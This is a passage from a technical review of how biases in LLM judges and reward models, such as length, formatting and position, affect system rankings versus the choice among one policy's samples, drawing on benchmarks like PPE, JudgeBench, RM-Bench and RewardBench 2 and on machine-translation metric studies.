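*CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) measured variation in length, one aspect of style. It sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 13 open models, using prompts from seven datasets. For one model and one prompt, the standard deviation of length averaged 7% to 45% of the mean, depending on the model and dataset, and was highest for some models on programming tasks. For answers averaging 400 words, that is a standard deviation of 28 to 180 words.

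Answers from one model also vary less in length than answers from different models. On the same dataset, average lengths differed between models by up to several hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while one model's samples had standard deviations from a few dozen tokens to a couple of hundred. Some models are much more consistent than others. In the plastic-bottle study, Llama 3.3 70B listed 19 ideas with a standard deviation of 1.4, while GPT 5.1 listed 216 with a standard deviation of 132. A judge's preference for long lists would have had almost no difference in length to act on among Llama's samples, but it could have decided most choices among GPT 5.1's.

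A model's longer answers can be worse than its shorter ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that incorrect answers were much longer than correct ones during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. In that case, the correlation c between quality and a bias toward length would be negative, so the bias would favor the wrong answers.

Formatting depends more on the model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counts bold text, headers and lists in the output of many models and shows clear differences between them. A judge biased toward headers would therefore favor some models over others. When all the answers come from one model, a formatting bias can affect the choice only if the model uses that formatting in some answers but not others.

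Models also tend to vary less in style than people do. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 67 linguistic features in texts by people and by models. The models varied less in four of the five kinds of text, all except spoken language. The texts cover many subjects, so this is only indirect evidence of how much repeated answers to one prompt vary.

### How strongly judges respond to style

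A difference in style between two answers biases the verdict only if the judge responds to it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this response with pairs of answers that had the same content, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. In one set, one answer used markdown (headers, bullet points and bold text) and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no preference.

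| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, in which case preferring it would not be a bias. To check, Soumik had two people compare the answers in 30 of the formatting pairs. The two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges was wide.

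These scores measure how often style decides a choice when quality is equal, not how large a quality gap it could override. The pairs also have extreme differences in style. One model's samples seldom differ as much as fully formatted text and plain prose do, and because the standard deviation of their lengths is 7% to 45% of the mean, one sample will rarely be 2.8 times as long as another.

*PIKA* (2025) gives more realistic data on length because it uses ordinary candidate answers. A reward model picked the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length played no role. Under the bell-curve assumption, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between length and score within a prompt, which agrees with the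 0.31 measured across all the answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two reward models that their developers had trained to have no length bias.

A correlation of 0.3 means length accounts for about 9% of the variance in scores. If all of that were bias and the rest were quality, the bias-to-quality ratio would be 0.31, and length alone would flip about 10% of pairs. The real figure could be lower, because longer answers are sometimes better, or higher, because some of the remaining variance is not quality either.

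## Why judge errors fall on close pairs and barely disturb system rankings

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the order of two answers affected a judge's verdict far more when the answers came from similar models. They had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions and showed it each pair in both orders. One answer was always by Vicuna-13B. When the other was by ChatGPT, reversing the order changed the verdict on 37 questions (46.3%). When it was by Alpaca-13B, which lost to Vicuna on 92.5% of the questions in either order, the reversal changed only four verdicts (5.0%).

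A strong enough position bias also changes verdicts between answers that differ widely in quality. With ChatGPT as the judge, reversing the order of the answers changed 82.5% of the verdicts between Vicuna and ChatGPT and 52.5% of those between Vicuna and Alpaca. The judge favored whichever answer came second, so Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

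If a judge adds d points to whichever answer comes first, reversing the order changes the verdict only when the answers differ in quality by less than d. A length bias varies in size from pair to pair, but its flips concentrate on close pairs for the same reason. In the bell-curve model behind the flip formula, a judge with a bias-to-quality ratio of 0.2 flips the verdict on 6% of all pairs. It flips 24% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality, which accounts for about 94% of its flips, and practically none of the quarter farthest apart.

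Wang, Li and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the gap between GPT-4's own two scores. Reversing the order of the answers often changed the verdict when the gap was one point or less on a ten-point scale, and seldom did when it was three points or more. This check is partly circular, because when the judge gives two answers nearly the same score, a small shift in scores can reverse the verdict, whatever the answers' true quality. A better test measures the gap without using the judge.

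### Consistency on the closest and farthest pairs

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six fairly small judges compare pairs of texts that people had already rated, showing them each pair in both orders. The texts were 200 reading excerpts from the CLEAR collection, in which teachers had compared texts by how easy they are for students to understand, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had graded from 1 to 6.

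The table gives the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same text both times. "Closest" is the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings, and "farthest" is the quarter with the largest. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the texts and people's ordering.

| Judge | Excerpts: closest | Excerpts: farthest | Excerpts: ranking | Essays: closest | Essays: farthest | Essays: ranking |
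|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Every judge was more consistent on the farthest pairs in both collections. The direction of the position bias was less stable. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it had favored the first text in 97% of cases for the excerpts but 3% for the essays.

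The same pattern appears in recorded speech. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to choose the better of two recordings and measured the gap between the recordings by listeners' average ratings. The best reward model was wrong on 20% of the pairs overall but on 40% or more of those with the smallest gaps.

Judges also agree with one another less when the models they compare are similar. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement between judges averaged 78%. It was highest for GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o and for Gemini 3 Pro against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and lowest for two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

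Some recent judges have almost no overall preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when judges see every pair in both orders. Across 21 judges, the distance ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. However, opposite preferences cancel out in this measure, so a judge that contradicted itself on many close pairs would still score zero if it favored the first answer in half of them and the second in the other half.

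### People waver on close pairs too

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had called it "much better" and in 17 of the 29 pairs (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

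With so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Still, the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing a reward model and kept 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgments.

People also agree with each other less often when the same model wrote both answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed each pair to two people in opposite orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying strength, and for 33.2% when one model had written them all.

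Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared writing by pairs of frontier models and agreed barely more often than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Some readers relied mostly on how engaging and authentic a text was, while others weighed many qualities. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the narrow gap between the models, so that readers' different priorities determined their choices. On pairs like these, a judge that disagrees with one reader may agree with another, so it is hard to say which verdicts are errors.

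### The Bradley–Terry argument

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs makes judges look worse than they are, because a ranking hardly depends on those pairs. Their reasoning starts from the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each text in place of a reward score. A program that ranks texts adjusts the strengths until the observed verdicts are as probable as possible. If text 1 is stronger than text 2 by Δ, its probability of winning is e^Δ times text 2's, so the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by exactly Δ:

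log P(text 1 wins) − log P(text 2 wins) = Δ

The program adds up these logarithms over all the verdicts, so reversing one verdict changes the total by the size of the gap, Δ. If Δ is 0.1, the two probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%, and a reversal changes the total by 0.1. If Δ is 3, they are about 95% and 5%, and a reversal changes the total by 3, thirty times as much.

On this view, the model predicts contradictory verdicts on close pairs, and they average out over many comparisons. An error on a far pair is strong evidence that the judge's standard differs from that of the human raters, and such errors tend to push a text's score in the same direction each time. The usual measures of a judge, such as its rate of agreement with people or its consistency when the order changes, count every pair equally, so errors on close pairs affect these measures much more than they affect the ranking.

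A verdict's penalty in log-probability doesn't exactly measure the damage it does to a ranking, so Brocai and Becker also ran a simulation. They drew the strengths of the texts from a normal distribution and generated human verdicts with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Then they built artificial judges that each agreed with exactly 60% of the human verdicts and differed only in how the other 40% were distributed over the pairs. The disagreements ranged from evenly spread over all pairs to concentrated on far pairs. The more a judge's disagreements fell on far pairs, the worse its ranking was.

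The result held when the strengths followed a uniform distribution and when the simulated people no longer chose at random. It was weaker for judges that chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. It also weakened as overall agreement rose, because all the judges then ranked the texts almost perfectly.

The results from real judges fit the argument. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the farthest pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. With only 12 points, these two weaker correlations are not distinguishable from chance.

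In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B's verdict changed with the order of the texts on 78% of the excerpt pairs, always in favor of the first text. Its ranking was still about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, whose verdict changed on 22%. The program counts these contradictions as ties when it combines the two orders, so the remaining verdicts come from pairs in which the gap between the texts was wide enough to overcome the position bias. Those verdicts were enough to put the texts in roughly the right order.

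Ties also explain most of the apparent inconsistency in these judges' preferences. A judge may see no difference between A and B or between B and C and still prefer A to C, just as a person may not notice one extra grain of sugar in coffee but will notice a spoonful. True cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, almost never occurred.

The argument also fits Han and Kim's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with voters on single comparisons but ranked nine systems almost as the voters did. However, Brocai and Becker tested only small judges and only school texts. They expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder, for example on leaderboards of frontier models with similar abilities.

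### System scores and sentence scores in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had the same problem with older automatic metrics. BLEU, the best known, scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests metrics by comparing their scores with human ratings for whole systems and for single segments, which are usually sentences.

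A system's human score is reproducible because it averages many ratings, unlike the rating of a single sentence. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, explain that a reliable score for one translated sentence would take at least 15 ratings, more than the organizers could collect. For the sentence-level test, they instead paired translations and discarded every pair whose ratings were within 25 points of each other on a 100-point scale. This left 62,586 of 177,492 pairs for Chinese to English.

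For whole systems, the metrics seemed reliable, correlating with human scores at up to about 0.9. But when Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared only the best systems in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, the correlation fell in seven of 18 language pairs. Among the top four systems, it was close to zero or negative.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether the metrics were less reliable on strong systems. They calculated the correlation with human judgments for every group of four systems adjacent in rank, and it was unstable throughout. From German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. With only four systems, chance explains part of these swings. The rest probably comes from how close the systems were, since the correlation did not fall consistently as quality rose.

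A few very bad systems can make a useless metric appear to agree closely with human scores. For English-to-German translation, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers.

Developers mostly used BLEU to decide whether a new system was slightly better than an old one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that a gain of one or two BLEU points, the size that most papers reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. They also compared the errors of five metrics across 1,362 pairs of systems. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five, so a vote among the metrics would not have corrected those errors.

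Rankings are therefore robust to a judge's errors only if the systems are far enough apart in quality. The Bradley–Terry argument also depends on this condition, because it uses pairs of systems that are far apart to keep the ranking stable.

### A cue that separates models but not samples

Judges can also identify the better model in ways that don't help them pick the better answer. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models solve problems from three mathematics collections and then judge one another's solutions. For each pair, the judge had to decide whether the first solution, the second, both or neither was right. The answers can be checked, so the quality gap doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

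When two models disagreed and only the stronger one was right, the judges did well, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes came close to 100% accuracy. When only the weaker one was right, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The difference in ability between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The judges apparently favored answers that looked like the work of a better model.

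Stephan and colleagues suspected that style was the cue, so they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word frequencies or from sequences of parts of speech. These predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts without access to the reasoning. Part of that accuracy may come from some of the four verdicts being more common than others, so style may have decided a smaller share.

This bias helps when ranking models. The large judges consistently chose more answers from the stronger model of a pair, and even the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. But they helped less with selecting answers. The answers Llama 3.1 70B chose were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model alone, and the gain for Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.9 points. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote over the three answers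 worked at least as well on average.

Samples from one policy all come from the same model, so the judge cannot use this cue. Across models, the judge's bias toward a strong model's style is positively correlated with quality, which makes the judge look more accurate than its reading of the mathematics alone would. Within one model, most of that correlation should disappear, though some may survive because a model's clearer solutions could also be more often correct. Stephan and colleagues left single-model pairs out of this part of their analysis, so the size of the loss is unknown.

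### When every pair is close

Ranking works despite a judge's errors because it includes pairs that differ widely in quality, and because each text or system is compared many times. In training, by contrast, the judge compares samples from one policy, which are mostly close in quality on open-ended tasks, and a sample in a preference pair may be judged only once.

A single wrong verdict on a close pair does little harm in training, because the winning answer is nearly as good as the losing one. Many such verdicts can do harm together if the winning answers share a trait. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 pairs of equally good answers and the judge chooses the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these verdicts would score the longer answer 0.41 points higher, because a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 makes the verdicts most probable. A policy trained against this reward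 model would learn to write longer answers, even though they are no better.

The argument that close-pair errors average out applies to position bias but not to length bias. Length bias leads to the same verdict whichever answer comes first, so the judge looks consistent.

Brocai and Becker describe two judges that agree with people at the same rate. One is accurate on far pairs but decides close ones by a crude rule such as length, and the other is accurate on close pairs but crude on far ones. They point out that the first is much better for ranking. The second should be better for choosing among one policy's samples, because most of those pairs are close. A judge that decides close pairs by length would reward length in most of its verdicts, while the other would usually pick the better answer, and few pairs would be far enough apart to expose its weakness. Brocai and Becker studied only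 ranking, and nobody has tested this reversal directly.

Some tasks also produce far pairs. On problems that a policy solves about half the time, many pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so accuracy on far pairs matters too. Brocai and Becker make a similar point about mathematics and code, where close pairs are less common if the candidates differ clearly in skill.

On open-ended tasks, though, the most informative test of a judge used for training is how well it decides close pairs, which test sets often leave out. WMT and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded them with good reason, because human ratings couldn't establish which answer was better. The accuracy they report therefore applies only to pairs with a clear gap in quality. The choice of test pairs can also change how much judges seem to differ. In *Reliability without Validity*, the kappas of the same 21 judges ranged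 from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

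## How judges perform when every answer comes from one model

Researchers can reproduce the training situation by drawing many samples from one model on questions with checkable answers and testing whether a judge picks the right ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took prompts from five benchmarks and drew 32 answers per prompt from one of four models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini). Each benchmark's checker marked the answers right or wrong. To measure pairwise accuracy, they paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge that guesses scores 0.50.

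| Judge | Mean | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
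| Longer answer wins | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The table shows five of the judges and a rule that always prefers the longer answer. The means for all the real judges ranged from 0.56 to 0.69. Claude 3.5 averaged 0.68 when prompted to work out its own answer first, and 0.59 with a simpler prompt. These results are from 2024, and later judges have done better on similar tests.

The length rule was close to chance everywhere except in coding, where it scored 0.31, so the wrong programs were usually longer. Always choosing the shorter program would have scored about 0.69, higher than every real judge except Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. A judge with a bias toward longer answers would therefore have tended to choose the wrong program.

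Some of the variation in length came from the coding prompts. Some models wrote almost identical programs from one sample to the next, so Frick and colleagues told the models to write comments explaining each part of the code. This made the answers longer and more varied.

They also widened the spread of quality by dropping prompts that a model always or never answered correctly and, with some exceptions, those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were right. On the remaining prompts, σ_q is at least 0.3, and between 18% and 50% of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. By comparison, if a policy is right 95% of the time, fewer than 10% of its pairs are mixed, and two thirds of groups of eight have no wrong answer. For the same reason, Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to write the answers for their best-of-16 test, because stronger models' samples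 were correct too often to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

### Choosing from more samples

Frick and colleagues also measured how a judge's choices change as it gets more answers to choose from. For each K from 1 to 32, they drew K of a prompt's answers at random, took the one the judge scored highest, and recorded how often it was right. The resulting best-of-K curve starts at the model's own accuracy, because at K = 1 the judge has only one answer to pick. A perfect judge would reach 1.0 at K = 32, because every prompt they kept has at least one right answer.

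Real judges fell far short of that. Athene-RM-70B, the best judge, picked a correct answer from 32 Gemma-2-9b-it samples 68% of the time. Some judges did worse when they had more samples to choose from. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward's highest accuracy at any number of samples averaged 56.5% over the benchmarks, but its accuracy with all 32 was 46.2%. The decline was most noticeable in coding, where many reward models' picks got worse as the number of samples grew.

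The bell-curve formula for best-of-n can't produce a curve that rises and then falls. The likely cause of such a curve is extreme scores, which Shapira and colleagues' exact version of the formula allows for. If a few wrong answers have some feature that the judge rewards heavily, they rarely turn up among four samples but often do among 32.

Translation researchers had already used selection to expose a judge's weaknesses. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) translated between German and English, drawing 100 translations of each sentence from one system. An automatic metric then chose the translation with the highest average similarity to all the samples. The study compared two older metrics, BLEU and chrF++, with COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. Such neural metrics agree with people better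 than the older ones do.

COMET chose more translations with wrong numbers than BLEU or chrF++ did. In one translation it chose, the year a musician left a band changed from 1970 to 1980. When Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand, they found that 4.4% of the numbers were wrong with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% with two versions of COMET.

To find out why, they made small changes to a human translation and measured how the score changed. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, while changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. Replacing the whole translation with another good human translation moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down, which is three times the effect of changing a number.

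An earlier test at the Conference on Machine Translation did not reveal the problem. It paired a correct translation with one containing swapped numbers, and COMET mostly preferred the correct one. When COMET selects from 100 samples that also differ in wording, its penalty for a wrong number is too small to determine its choice.

The system's normal output, which comes from a search for the most probable translation, contained fewer errors than the samples and had the fewest wrong numbers of all. COMET's weakness with numbers may therefore matter less for evaluating ordinary translations than for choosing among samples. COMET was also less sensitive to numbers than to nouns when the comparison was with human translations, so the weakness was not just a side effect of comparing samples with one another.

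Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples that had a wrong number or name and a lower score. The retrained metric chose fewer wrong numbers but still did not beat the older metrics. Its correlation with human scores for whole systems differed from the original's by no more than 0.006 on average, so a test based on ranking systems would hardly have detected the weakness or the partial fix.

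### Ranking models and training a policy

PPE compares ranking ability with usefulness in training more directly. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 of Llama's own answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random rank became the rejected one. Votes on Chatbot Arena then gave each trained model a rating. Llama's rating before DPO was 1178.

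The table compares these ratings with three measures of the reward models. The first column of figures gives mean pairwise accuracy on one model's samples. The next two are based on 16,038 votes on answers by 20 other models. They give how often the reward model agreed with a single vote, and the rank correlation between the reward model's ranking of those 20 models and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on one model's samples | Agreement with single votes | Ranking of 20 models | Trained policy's rating |
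|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
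| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models most accurately but was the worst at both kinds of single comparison, and the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained one. Across all nine judges, the trained policy's rating has a correlation of about 0.7 with how often the judge agreed with single votes, 0.6 with its accuracy on one model's samples, and zero with the accuracy of its ranking. This supports the argument that errors that average out in a ranking can still matter in training.

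With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance, and each rating is uncertain by about ten points. The outcome was also decided by human vote, which depends on more than correctness. *R-Align* (2026) points out that DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the result may not carry over to methods in which the policy keeps generating new answers.

Malik and colleagues tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and found that a reward model's accuracy alone did not ensure a large improvement in the policy. A reward model built on Llama scored 72.9 on their benchmark and did well in best-of-16, but PPO with it raised a Tulu policy's score on a set of downstream tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model from the policy's own family scored lower on the benchmark, at 68.7, but raised the policy's score to 59.8.

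### Answers from one model or from several

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and gives three reasons for not using two different models. A weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot. A judge could go by each model's style without checking the reasoning, as Stephan and colleagues suspected their judges did. And because language models tend to favor their own writing, the results would be skewed whenever the judge had written one of the answers.

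JudgeBench drew several answers from GPT-4o to each of a set of difficult questions and kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each language-model judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chooses the first answer would score zero. A reward model can't contradict itself in this way, so its chance level is 50%.

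GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, although four of them were right on exactly half of the 42 coding pairs.

A judge's accuracy was usually close to its success at solving the same problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of them and had a judging accuracy of 56.6%. This is a problem for training, because a judge no more capable than the policy will struggle on the questions the policy gets wrong. To test this, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only to 53.9%. The second set may be harder in general, which would explain some of Claude's drop, but GPT-4o's much smaller drop suggests that it doesn't explain most of it.

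Malik and colleagues found no such difficulty in their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the judge usually has to find the one good answer among four. On the factuality questions, sets of answers from one model were not clearly harder or easier to judge than sets that mixed several models' answers. This counts against the idea that answers from one model are always harder to judge, but it is compatible with the formulas. Both kinds of set had one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so the gap in quality was about the same. In training, samples from one policy are hard to judge mainly because that gap is often narrower.

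### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests how much a judge favors style over correctness. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the answers, both right and wrong. They planted the errors in the chat answers, while those in mathematics and code arose naturally over repeated sampling. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. The judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer. "Normal" accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy on pairs where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer does.

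The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. A hard accuracy near 50% means that, in a typical pair, style raised the wrong answer's score about as much as correctness raised the right answer's. Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A few judges did better on hard pairs than on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently preferred short answers.

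These pairs differ in style far more than most samples from one policy do. In the chat questions, the short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350. Normal accuracy is therefore probably the better guide to training, while hard accuracy shows what could happen if a policy drifted toward a style the judge prefers. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this with four reward models. Policies trained with the reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat lost less of their score when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting.

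### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Judges that reason at length before answering have improved most on these tests. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest, where it was right on all 42 coding pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 comparison, reports a top JudgeBench kappa of 0.88, which corresponds to about 94% accuracy if chance agreement is 50%.

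Ordinary reward models have changed less. Of the 17 that Malik and colleagues trained for their PPO experiments in 2025, the best scored 64.6% on PPE's correctness questions and 71.2% on RM-Bench, about the same as the leading models of 2024.

One part of RewardBench 2 tests whether judges can tell which answer follows a precise instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Malik and colleagues took all four answers in each of these sets from one model, so that they would be similar in general quality and differ mainly in whether they obeyed the instruction. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B found the right answer 66.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%, where chance is 25%. This was the hardest part for all three, which averaged 84.1% (the best in 2025), 79.5% and 76.5% on the whole benchmark. The same-model design may not be the cause of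 the lower scores, since many of these instructions are hard to check by reading. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports much lower averages for several small judge set-ups with 4 or 8 billion parameters, between 47.6% and 56.5% over five of the benchmark's six parts.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still uses all four tests. The answers in these tests mostly come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and a current judge can probably solve many of the questions itself. High scores therefore don't show how well that judge would choose among answers from an equally strong policy, whose mistakes would be on harder questions.

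### Equally correct answers

In most of these tests, every comparison includes at least one right and one wrong answer. Many biases matter most when both answers are right, and a judge's accuracy on mixed pairs doesn't reveal them.

The exception is a part of RewardBench 2 called Ties, which has 102 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a judge must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and keep the gap between the right and wrong answers wider than the gap between its highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The scores in the Wimbledon example, where two correct names were 18 points apart, would fail both requirements. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1 on Ties and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2.

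The questions in Ties have short answers such as "red" or "green", which leave little room for differences in length or formatting. The set therefore detects arbitrary preferences between answers but provides little evidence about the biases most likely to matter for longer answers.

The other tests can miss a large length bias. A judge that always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, but chooses the longer answer when both are right or both are wrong, would score 100% on PPE's pairs, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. If a policy answers 95% of questions correctly, about 90% of its pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, and this judge would decide all of them by length.

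## How training methods turn small score differences into large updates

When a judge decides close pairs by length, the harm to the policy depends on how strongly the training method responds to small score gaps. Some methods scale the update with the gap, so a difference of 0.01 hardly changes the policy. Others keep only the winning answer or normalize the scores to a standard spread, so a difference of 0.01 can change the policy as much as a gap of several points.

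### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps only the winner. For each pair, it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Let z be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log(1/(1 + e^(−βz)))

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The judge's scores do not appear in this formula. When training starts, z is zero for every pair, so every pair pulls on z with the same strength, β/2. The pull weakens as z grows, but that depends on what the policy has learned so far and not on the judge's original gap.

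In the example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model scored a wrong answer only 0.18 points above the correct one. A developer who turns these two scores into a preference pair records only which answer won, so DPO treats the result like a win by three points. Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners also discards the margin.

Fitting a new reward model to the pairs can also widen the gap. If the judge is a trained reward model that slightly favors longer answers, the longer of two equally good answers wins every time. A larger gap always fits those results better, so the gap in the new reward model keeps growing as long as training continues. A preference worth 0.01 points in the old reward model can grow to several points in the new one. If the judge instead decides near-ties at random, opposite verdicts cancel and the fitted gap stays small.

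### Updates in proportion to the gap

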